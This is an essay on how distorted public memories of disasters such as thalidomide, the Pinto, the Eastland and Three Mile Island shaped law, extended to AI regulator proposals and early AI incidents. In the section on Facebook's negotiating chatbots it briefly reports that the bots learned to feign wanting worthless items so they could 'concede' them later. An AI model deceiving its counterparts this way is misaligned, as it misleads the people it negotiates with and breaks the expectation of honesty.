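Jasanoff attributes these differences to each country's "civic epistemology", its customary way of deciding which public claims to believe. Britain trusted an experienced judge, and the United States trusted a bipartisan commission. India had no inquiry that all sides accepted, so rival accounts survived in protests and lawsuits. The explanation is plausible, but Jasanoff admits that the three disasters have little in common. A gas leak at a foreign company's plant might have led to decades of litigation in Britain too. Separating the country's influence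 from the disaster's would require the same disaster in several countries.

### A test for mismatched remedies

Lawmakers always have to choose among causes, and choosing one doesn't make them wrong. To call a law a mismatched remedy, one needs evidence of three things:

1. The record names one cause.
2. Lawmakers cite a different cause.
3. The rule follows the cause they cited.

If the record doesn't give the cause of an incident, nobody can say that lawmakers got it wrong. If lawmakers cited the right cause but still passed an irrelevant rule, something else must explain the mismatch, such as an old bill that happened to be ready. If they cited a false cause but adopted a rule that fits the record, the error didn't harm the law's design. Most incidents have several documented causes, so a law that addresses only one may be incomplete without being mismatched.

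### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the 1938 drug law, the agency could hold up a new drug if the company had not shown it to be safe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly asked for better evidence, and grew more suspicious after reading that some British patients had developed nerve damage. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

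American safety review had kept thalidomide off the market, but patients still received it through what Richardson-Merrell called clinical trials. The company had given more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors, some of whom never told patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA counted 17 births in the United States affected by the drug, including some to women who had obtained it abroad.

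The law Congress passed in October 1962 is best known for requiring companies to prove that a new drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The proposal came from Senator Estes Kefauver, whose hearings on the drug industry began in 1959 and dealt mainly with high prices. Witnesses complained that patients were paying for medicines that did nothing. Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961, seven months before thalidomide was withdrawn in Germany, and by June 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it badly. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had blocked thalidomide, and the bill's prospects improved within weeks.

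The efficacy rule had little to do with the cause of the disaster, but it isn't a clear case of distorted memory. Its supporters already wanted the rule and got the votes because of the news, so they did not need to believe that thalidomide had failed as a sedative. Other parts of the law closely matched what had happened. Congress tightened control over experimental drugs, required researchers to obtain patients' consent in most cases, and ended the system under which a drug could go on sale simply because the FDA had not objected in time.

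The rule also proved useful for reasons unrelated to birth defects. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective. A rule can therefore be "mismatched" to the incident that prompted it and still be useful.

Thalidomide also allows a comparison between countries, which Jasanoff's three disasters did not. Britain responded in 1963 with a committee that reviewed the safety of new drugs, at first with the industry's voluntary cooperation. West Germany had the most victims but didn't require full proof of efficacy until a 1976 law. The United States had the fewest victims of the three but acted first and adopted the most demanding rule, largely because Kefauver's bill was already before Congress.

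### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto was a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. As the story is remembered, Ford executives knew that an $11 part would stop the car from catching fire in rear-end crashes, but left it out because they calculated that paying for 180 deaths would cost less. In Stone's terms this is a story of intent, because in it the company knowingly let people burn.

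The calculation is real. As Mother Jones published it in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977), it ran:

- Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000, plus 180 serious injuries × $67,000, plus 2,100 burned vehicles × $700, or about $49.5 million.
- Costs: 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks × $11, or about $137.5 million.

But the calculation was about fuel leaks when a car rolls over, as the magazine's own heading stated. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that Ford prepared the calculation because the company expected a federal safety rule. According to WardsAuto's summary of *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the document concerned American vehicles in general, was meant for regulators and did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. The calculation's figure of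 12.5 million vehicles, about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built, supports the finding that it was not specific to the Pinto.

The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) argue in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that there never was a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as a routine product of separate departments working within the habits of their industry and the regulations of the time. The public blamed a handful of villains instead of this more complex cause.

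Some of the accusation is accurate. Viscusi quotes another Ford document that recommended deferring fuel-system safety measures on all affected cars until 1976, to save $20.9 million. Regulators also concluded in 1978 that the Pinto's tank was defective, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. The regulators had linked 27 deaths to fires after rear-end crashes, far fewer than the 500 to 900 that *Mother Jones* had suggested. So people are right that Ford weighed safety against money, but they remember the wrong document and overestimate the number of deaths.

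Those who correct the story disagree about where Ford got its $200,000 figure for the cost of a death. Viscusi writes that Ford took it from typical court awards, while WardsAuto traces it to federal regulators. WardsAuto seems to be right, because *Mother Jones* had printed a 1972 government table that put the cost at $200,725.

The figure was too low, whatever its origin. To value a life, economists now usually start from the extra pay that workers accept for a small added risk of death. If 10,000 workers each want $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 risk, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US transport department was using that value when Viscusi wrote, which is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. Ford's calculation would have favoured the rollover change at any value above about $690,000.

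Federal regulators had already adopted a rear-end crash test, which applied to new cars from the 1977 model year, before the magazine made the memo famous, so the memory of the memo did not produce a mismatched safety standard. Any effect on the law would have to be in the courts, where jurors decide whether a company deserves punishment. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned in a Pinto at age 13. Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The judge reduced them to $3.5 million.

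### How jurors react to written risk analysis

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* reports a survey of almost 500 Americans eligible for jury service, which tested whether people punish a company for weighing lives against costs even when it does so carefully. A smaller study of 206 people followed. Participants read that a car maker could have prevented ten deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, on an electrical design, but had not done so. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The account of the company's reasoning varied between groups.

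| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

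The company that used the regulators' value of $3 million per life received the heaviest punishment, even though it had followed the government's own method correctly. Preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million by that method but would have cost $40 million. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. Explaining why companies do such studies removed the extra penalty for doing one, but the median award was still no lower than for a company that had done no analysis.

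The experiment shows a strong dislike of written trade-offs, but it doesn't show what causes it. Viscusi did not report whether participants remembered the Pinto, and people who had never heard of it might react the same way. Participants also answered a survey without deliberating or hearing lawyers argue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that included work by Viscusi, because Exxon, a party to the case, had helped fund it.

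Real verdicts are consistent with this, though they are not a representative sample. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 analysis in which GM engineer Edward Ivey valued preventing fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror objected that people seemed "just like numbers" to the company. But jurors in such cases had other reasons to be angry, including the injuries themselves, and higher courts sometimes overturned the awards.

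Viscusi believes car makers responded by no longer writing analyses that weighed a defect's dangers against the cost of fixing it. In 2014 regulators fined GM $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch, which by the company's later count had killed 124 people. A 315-page report that GM commissioned mentioned no such analysis of the switch. The company had told employees to avoid the word "defect", and staff used the term "GM nod" for when everyone in a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it.

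This is the most harmful effect that anyone has attributed to the Pinto story, because a company that stops studying its risks will miss some it could have fixed. But the evidence is circumstantial. GM's report did not blame past verdicts for the silence, and a company may avoid written warnings just because any admission of a fault can help a plaintiff. Viscusi proposes protecting companies in court if they analyse risks using the government's methods and its value for a life. Plaintiffs could not then use an analysis that found a safety measure too expensive, but they could still use one that favoured a measure the company rejected.

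### Lifeboats after the *Titanic*

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboats for 1,178. British and American inquiries criticised both the shortage of lifeboats and the ship's speed through an area of known ice. The public mostly remembers the shortage of lifeboats. That memory is incomplete but accurate, and the rules that followed addressed a real cause of death.

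Within weeks of the Titanic's sinking, American inspectors began basing the number of lifeboats a ship needed on its passengers rather than its tonnage. Congress then included lifeboat requirements in the Seamen's Act of March 1915. The sailors' union had campaigned for years for the rest of that law, which improved working conditions and stopped employers from having deserters jailed. As with thalidomide, a disaster helped a bill that was mainly meant to address other problems.

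On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled onto its side at a dock in the Chicago River, killing 844 people. A review on the publisher's page for Hilton's *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) states that alterations and extra lifeboats and rafts had made the ship unstable. If so, a lifeboat law meant to prevent drownings contributed to the disaster.

Some of the evidence supports this. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of a rival steamship company, warned a Senate committee that the proposed rules would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one on the Great Lakes to capsize. Christensen (2015) reports in *Remembering the Eastland* that the ship's owners added three lifeboats and six rafts in early July 1915, weighing an estimated 10 to 14 tons. They put them on the top deck, where added weight destabilizes a ship most. By the day of the disaster the *Eastland*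 had 11 lifeboats and 37 rafts, compared with six lifeboats when it was new.

The ship had been in danger long before the *Titanic* sank. Its builders had apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck after calculating its stability. In July 1904 it leaned so far to one side and then the other that it nearly capsized. Its ballast tanks had no gauges, so engineers guessed the water level from how long the pumps had run. In the spring of 1915 the owners laid 30 to almost 60 tons of concrete over rotting decks. The concrete weighed several times as much as the new boats and rafts, though it sat lower in the ship.

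The extra boats also let the owners carry more people. Inspectors had cut the limit to 2,000 passengers for the 1913 season because the ship had too few lifeboat places, and the additions raised it to 2,500. At an assumed 150 pounds each, another 500 passengers would have weighed more than 35 tons, and many would have stood on the upper decks. However, the *Eastland*'s licence had once allowed 2,800.

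The added boats probably made the ship less stable, but nobody can say whether it would have stayed upright without them. No one had measured its stability with an inclining test, in which engineers move known weights across a deck and record how far the ship leans. Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, thinks the original design and the long series of alterations made the accident inevitable.

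The Seamen's Act was not due to take effect until November 1915, so it did not compel the *Eastland*'s owners to add lifeboats that July. They did so partly because they expected the law and partly because existing rules already linked passenger numbers to lifeboats. Lawmakers had written the act to address a real cause of the *Titanic*'s death toll, but they wrongly applied a lesson from an ocean liner to shallow lake steamers without checking what the extra weight would do. Remembering the *Eastland* only as a ship that lifeboats sank is a worse error, because it leaves out eleven years of warnings.

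The *Eastland*'s record showed that the ship was unstable, and investigators recommended a remedy for instability. By 5 August a board of inquiry had proposed that naval architects approve ships' plans and any later alterations. On the same day, officials tested another steamer by piling 375 tons of sandbags along one side. Congress gave supervisors more control over passenger numbers in 1917, but the proposal for expert review of ships' plans took much longer. A rule about lifeboats had been easier to pass than one about metacentric height, the measure of how strongly a ship rights itself, perhaps because counting lifeboats requires no expertise.

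### Romano, Coffee and sunset clauses

Roberta Romano objects that Congress responds to crises by passing ready-made rules before it knows the facts. This objection holds even if nobody tells a false story about the crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she accuses Congress of responding reflexively to crises with massive increases in regulation, whatever the cost. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* notes that critics of this kind speak of "bubble laws".

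Romano's best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. One provision stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Romano reviewed the research and found that most studies had not linked such services to worse audits. Lawmakers had stronger support from Enron itself, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for the company in 2000 than from auditing it. Congress treated a real conflict of interest at one firm as a general cause of fraud, much as it had done with lifeboats.

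Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains that the clause would cover both the statute and the regulations under it, and would require a review. Romano would also give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions and try alternatives, so that the review would have some evidence to consider.

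John Coffee, who thinks that only a crisis can overcome the financial industry's resistance to reform, sees the opposite danger, that the industry will weaken a law once public anger fades. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while the industry is small, rich and always present. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, required outside auditors to check companies' financial controls, but Congress permanently exempted smaller companies in 2010 and gave many newly listed ones up to five years' relief in 2012. An expiry date would let the industry contest the law again after the public had lost interest.

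The disagreement is largely about whether a law's supporters or its opponents should have to win the next vote. Opponents of an ordinary statute need both houses of Congress and usually the president to repeal it, so a deadlock leaves it in force. A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win the same approval to renew it. A sunset clause helps if the law addressed a false cause, but it also endangers a good law that has powerful opponents.

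American experience doesn't show that expiry dates make lawmakers re-examine the evidence behind a law. Congress let the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire after ten years, while researchers were still debating its effects. In 2006 it renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act and made 14 permanent. Party politics and fear of another attack explain these outcomes at least as well as any review of the evidence.

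A sunset clause makes most sense when lawmakers vote before investigators report and a later finding would settle whether the rule was needed. It makes less sense when the cause was clear from the start and only industry resistance delayed the law. Compulsory review without automatic expiry would keep deadlock from favoring either side, but Congress could ignore the results, as it can now.

### Why a rule can outlast its story

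Correcting the public's memory of an incident rarely creates as much pressure to repeal a law as the incident created to pass it, because a revised finding years later lacks the victims, pictures and urgency of a disaster. Romano argues that checks and balances also make repeal hard. By then, companies have bought equipment and trained staff to comply with the rule, some of them sell the services it requires, and an agency has built a department around it. Politicians who propose abolishing the rule will also be blamed for the next accident.

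The suspicion that terrorists had brought down TWA Flight 800 in 1996 led to new airport security measures, most of which stayed in place after investigators traced the crash to a fuel tank. Regulators did not require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008. By then, the attacks of 2001 had given people a much better reason for airport security.

Many rules last because there are new reasons to keep them. Lawmakers can now defend the requirement to prove that a drug works without mentioning thalidomide, because the requirement keeps useless medicines off the market. When a rule is justified on its merits, correcting the public's memory of the incident that led to it is not an argument for repeal.

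The Pinto story has also lasted because it never became a rule that a legislature could repeal. It survives in lawyers' arguments, textbooks and jurors' expectations, and even specialists repeat it. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on Viscusi's experiment, recalled that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each Pinto based on a cost-benefit analysis. The comment appeared in a leading law journal in 2000, nine years after Schwartz had published the correction in another.

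### How often memory chose the rule

Public memory led to the wrong remedy less often than the claim about distorted memory suggests. Existing campaigns or drafts supplied much of the 1938 and 1962 drug laws, the Seamen's Act, Superfund and the Oil Pollution Act, and an incident helped get each one passed. The Clean Water Act is similar, since the Cuyahoga fire gave a symbol to people who already wanted federal action. None of these laws clearly meets all three conditions for a mismatched remedy. The measures that followed TWA Flight 800 come closest, but they responded to a fresh rumour rather than a settled memory.

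Incidents influenced what lawmakers added to pending bills. Congress required proof of safety after the elixir deaths, lifeboats for all after the *Titanic*, and tighter control of experimental drugs after thalidomide. Each addition addressed a cause that investigators had documented, so the remembered stories led lawmakers to reasonably good remedies, although the lifeboat rule was applied too broadly. The Pinto is the best example of a false memory influencing legal decisions. It seems to have done so through juries, but the evidence leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

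The tally covers only famous cases, but it changes where one should look for the effects of distorted memory. The main provisions of a crisis law were often written years earlier for other reasons. Distorted memory is more likely to shape the late amendments and the verdicts of people who never read the investigators' report.

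## Remembered nuclear accidents in arguments about AI law

Memories of an accident can also enter arguments about an unrelated technology. In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested an independent AI safety agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked new plants. His reply fits a familiar story in which the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania frightened the public, regulators overreacted and the United States stopped building reactors.

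### What happened at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of one of Three Mile Island's two reactors stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the core, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the valve then stuck open while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. Because the tank was nearly full, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core lost water, overheated and partly melted.

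Very little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray and 100–125 a year from natural sources. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem. *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that several studies had found a negligible effect on physical health, though the accident had demoralised local people.

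The campaign group TMIA disputes these doses. Its *TMI 2 Fact Sheet* quotes the epidemiologist Steve Wing, whose reanalysis found more cancer in the paths of the radioactive plumes. Wing argued that such an increase would require much higher doses than officials had estimated. But government agencies collected thousands of samples of air, water, milk, soil and food, and found only very low levels of radioactive material from the accident.

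President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems", meaning problems with the organisations that built, ran and regulated reactors as well as with the operators. Engineers had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in a huge pipe, which equipment has to handle automatically. They had given much less attention to combinations of small faults, which are more common and develop slowly enough for a confused operator to make them worse.

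The Kemeny Commission also strongly criticized the NRC. Congress had created the agency in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but the commission quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The agency was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, staff could label it "generic" and license the next plant without solving it. GAO also reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

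After the accident, the NRC changed operator training, required better control room instruments and regular emergency drills, and placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect plants and compare their performance. These measures fit the causes the Kemeny Commission had documented. But the NRC also added many equipment requirements, although the commission had warned that the rules were already so complex that companies treated compliance as if it were safety.

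### Did the accident end reactor building?

The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2011) examined whether the Three Mile Island accident was mainly to blame for the American nuclear industry's troubles, and they give examples of this common claim. A 2006 article in the *New York Times Magazine* called it "received wisdom" that the industry's long decline began immediately after the accident, though it went on to complicate that account. The writer Mark Lynas later blamed the accident and the anti-nuclear movement for stopping dozens of half-built or proposed reactors.

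Federal data give a different chronology. The totals below come from the yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 59 | 41 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–84 | 0 | 60 | 2 | 19 |
| 1985–96 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 32 |

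Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975 and two in 1978. In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities cancelled almost three times as many reactors as they ordered. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 (43%) came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) puts the share at 40% for 1960 to 2010.

Nuclear plant construction continued after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC licensed 51 reactors to run at full power between 1980 and 1996, and nuclear plants generated more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979. But new projects stopped. After issuing two construction permits in 1979, the NRC approved no more new reactors until 2012.

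Slower growth in electricity demand best explains why reactor orders collapsed when they did. Koomey and Hultman show that electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil shocks. That slowdown lengthened the time demand takes to double from about ten years to 23. Utilities that had planned for the faster rate ended up with far too many power stations. They normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but the margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

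Two other developments came too late to explain the collapse but could have prevented a recovery. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to finance a plant that would earn nothing for years. A 1978 law opened the way for competing electricity producers, which meant investors rather than customers would have to pay for cost overruns.

The first argument that the Three Mile Island accident mattered is that most reactor cancellations came after it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, point out that companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Growth in the number of reactors under construction can't explain much of that increase, since subtracting licences from permits suggests that there were about 65 at the end of 1974 and more than 90 at the end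 of 1979.

There are good reasons to think the accident contributed to the cancellations. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. The accident also damaged public trust, because the industry had assured people that nothing like it could happen. President Carter was still calling for faster licensing in March 1979, but by April he was describing nuclear power as a last resort. However, high interest rates and excess capacity affected the same half-built plants in the same years, and counting cancellations can't separate their effects from the accident's.

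Poberejsky and Gex try to isolate the accident's effect with a synthetic control. They combine other countries into an artificial United States whose reactor construction resembles the real country's before 1979, then treat the later gap between the two as the accident's effect. They estimate that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident. The method works only if nothing else set the country apart at about the same time, but the 1978 electricity law did. The accident may also have discouraged construction in the comparison countries, which would make the estimate too low.

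Building two hundred more reactors would also have required orders to recover from almost nothing, and utilities would have had no use for more power stations even without the accident. Poberejsky and Gex write that the country issued no licences for new plants in the next 30 years, although the federal table lists 51 operating licences. They may have meant construction permits, but the mistake shows that specialists can also repeat the popular version.

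Orders had already fallen before the accident, so it did not cause the decline. The accident probably contributed to the cancellation of some half-built plants and made a recovery less likely, though the size of these effects is uncertain. People remember a real effect but mistake it for the main cause, and this changes which remedy they choose. Someone who thinks safety rules destroyed a healthy industry will want to relax them, while someone who knows about the earlier collapse will look first at demand and finance.

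### The nuclear regulator as a model or a warning for AI

Four questions help to test an argument that draws a lesson for AI from this history:

1. What does the argument need to be true about the past?
2. Is it true, once the years before the famous event are included?
3. Does AI share the feature that produced the result?
4. If the historical claim is wrong, does the conclusion still follow from the corrected one?

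In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, Khanna compared AI with electricity, nuclear energy and aviation, each of which has its own federal regulator. The proposal for an AI agency assumes little beyond the facts that Americans use dangerous technologies under specialised agencies and that AI is complex enough to need specialists. These facts show that such an agency is possible, but not that it would work well.

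The claim that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is independent needs more support. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, executive orders in 2025 let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rule-making and required shorter licensing timelines. Even in 1979, when the agency was formally independent, the Kemeny Commission thought it was too close to the industry. These problems don't defeat Khanna's case for a specialised regulator, but copying the NRC's structure would not guarantee independence from the president or the companies.

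Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, also begins with the NRC in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He calls for a five-member agency, arguing that several people deliberate better than one. He would prefer it to be independent, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow this. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

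Investigators of Three Mile Island recommended the opposite structure, with a single administrator replacing the NRC's commissioners, as Devanney notes in *TMI Lessons*. Sunstein may still be right about deliberation, but the nuclear commission's record in 1979 is poor evidence for his view. The broader case for an AI agency rests on present risks and public concern, so it doesn't depend on the NRC having worked well.

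Scholl's objection holds only if the NRC stopped plants that companies would otherwise have built. If "blocked" means refused, the record mostly contradicts the objection. The agency issued 46 construction permits in the four years before the accident, while utilities ordered only 13 reactors, and orders stopped after 1978. By the end of 2011, the NRC had received new applications for 28 reactors, according to *Nuclear Energy*, a federal statistical note. It has approved some of them since 2012, but companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

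If "blocked" means made too expensive, the objection is partly right. Costly rules can deter a company from ever applying, so a lack of refusals doesn't show that the regulator blocked nothing. Devanney, a critic of the NRC who favours nuclear power, makes this argument without relying on the story that the accident ended reactor building. An official can expect blame for an accident but seldom for a power station that nobody built. Devanney thinks reorganising the agency does not change these incentives or align its goals with society's need for cheap, clean electricity at a tolerable risk.

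That problem could arise in AI, especially if companies needed a licence before releasing a model. Sunstein leaves open whether the proposed commission should issue licences, but firmly supports powers to investigate, demand reports and impose penalties. Those powers can be used without making a company wait for permission. The comparison is weaker on economics, because a utility in 1980 often had more capacity than it could use, so delay was only one of its problems. For an AI company with plenty of customers, a licensing delay might be the main obstacle.

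The Trump administration has considered a model from financial regulation instead. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the administration was weighing an AI regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that supervises brokers. The new agency would vet the safety of AI models with industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

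Nuclear history offers some support for involving the industry, because INPO made plant operators answer to one another. But INPO worked alongside a government regulator that could order a reactor to shut down, so its example does not prove that self-regulation is enough.

The Option Space, a newsletter, uses Three Mile Island as an example of a warning shot that led to domestic reform but no treaty. It lists the reactor cancellations of 1980–1984 among the consequences but omits earlier cancellations. The omission does little harm to its main argument, that warning shots tend to produce international agreements only under conditions such as cross-border harm. It also doesn't affect a smaller point, that one accident can lead to institutions that others copy after the next. INPO, created after Three Mile Island, became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which nuclear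 companies founded after Chernobyl, and this is true whatever caused the cancellations.

### Calls for an international agency

Others want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Such comparisons are sound only if they correctly describe what the IAEA does.

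The IAEA, created in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and not out of a reactor accident. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it has much less power over reactor safety. After Three Mile Island it reassessed its safety standards, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 it began sending experts to review plants, but only at the host country's request. The two conventions of 1986 are binding but cover only warnings and assistance. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety sets binding obligations on how countries site, design and run reactors, but countries review one another's reports, and the agency can't enforce it.

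An argument that AI needs an IAEA because the IAEA made reactors safe overstates the agency's power over them. History better supports an argument for inspections to verify a treaty, but AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. In Lenta.ru's *Possibility of Creating an AI Counterpart to the IAEA Assessed* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls an AI version of the agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. This is a serious objection to tracking every model. It is a weaker objection to inspecting the large data centres where companies train the most advanced models, because such centres are harder to hide.

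Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, opposed global control of AI in an interview for RIA Novosti's *Grossi Opposes Global Control over Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His opposition doesn't settle whether such control would work, but it makes it harder to present the agency's experience as a simple endorsement of the idea.

The corrected history does support setting up an international body before a disaster, because the IAEA was already 29 years old when governments turned to it after Chernobyl. In November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Brussels Times reported no comparison with the IAEA, and the proposal can be justified without one.

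## Early AI incidents compared with how they are retold

AI has its own well-known incidents, some almost ten years old. Five cases from before 2026 allow a rough check of the fourth premise, that AI incidents go through the same process as older disasters. Two did serious harm, two were laboratory experiments and one never happened. Only the two harmful cases clearly count as incidents, but people often retell the others as incidents too.

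### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook taught chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the items differently and scored nothing if the two failed to agree. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations, and then rewarded them for good deals in practice negotiations. When both bots kept learning from practice, their wording drifted from English, because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn, and retrained it on the human examples after every four rounds of practice. Facebook gave the same explanation in its announcement.

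Neither account mentions an emergency, but an early news report, TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*, said the researchers "had to pause the experiment". By the end of July, the story was much more alarming. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted that Britain's *Sun* had asked whether machines were taking over, and that an Australian television channel had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

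Corrections followed within days. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) reported researcher Dhruv Batra's explanation that the team had reprogrammed the bots, not shut them down. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". The Independent wrote that the company had shut down the chats but that nobody had panicked.

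The worst error in the popular version is the motive. People who believe that frightened engineers shut the bots down may want the government to have emergency powers over AI laboratories, but the engineers actually changed a training setting, which is no reason for such powers. The alarming headlines also left out a more worrying result. The bots sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, a form of deceit that nobody had programmed. The shutdown story has not clearly influenced any law.

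### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A day later Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that any driver, human or automated, would have had difficulty avoiding her.

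The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reached a different conclusion in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held off braking for another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

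Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the journey. The board named this inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were watching the road. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

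People tend to remember either a driver who was watching television or a robot car that didn't see a pedestrian. The car did detect her, so the second version is wrong, and it implies that better sensors are the remedy. The first version is accurate about Vasquez, the driver, but leaves out the software and the company. It is also close to the board's statement of probable cause, so people can end up with a distorted account by repeating only the first line of an official report.

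The legal outcome matched the version that blames the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This doesn't show that the story misled prosecutors, since it is easier to prove a crime against a distracted driver than against a company with a poor safety culture.

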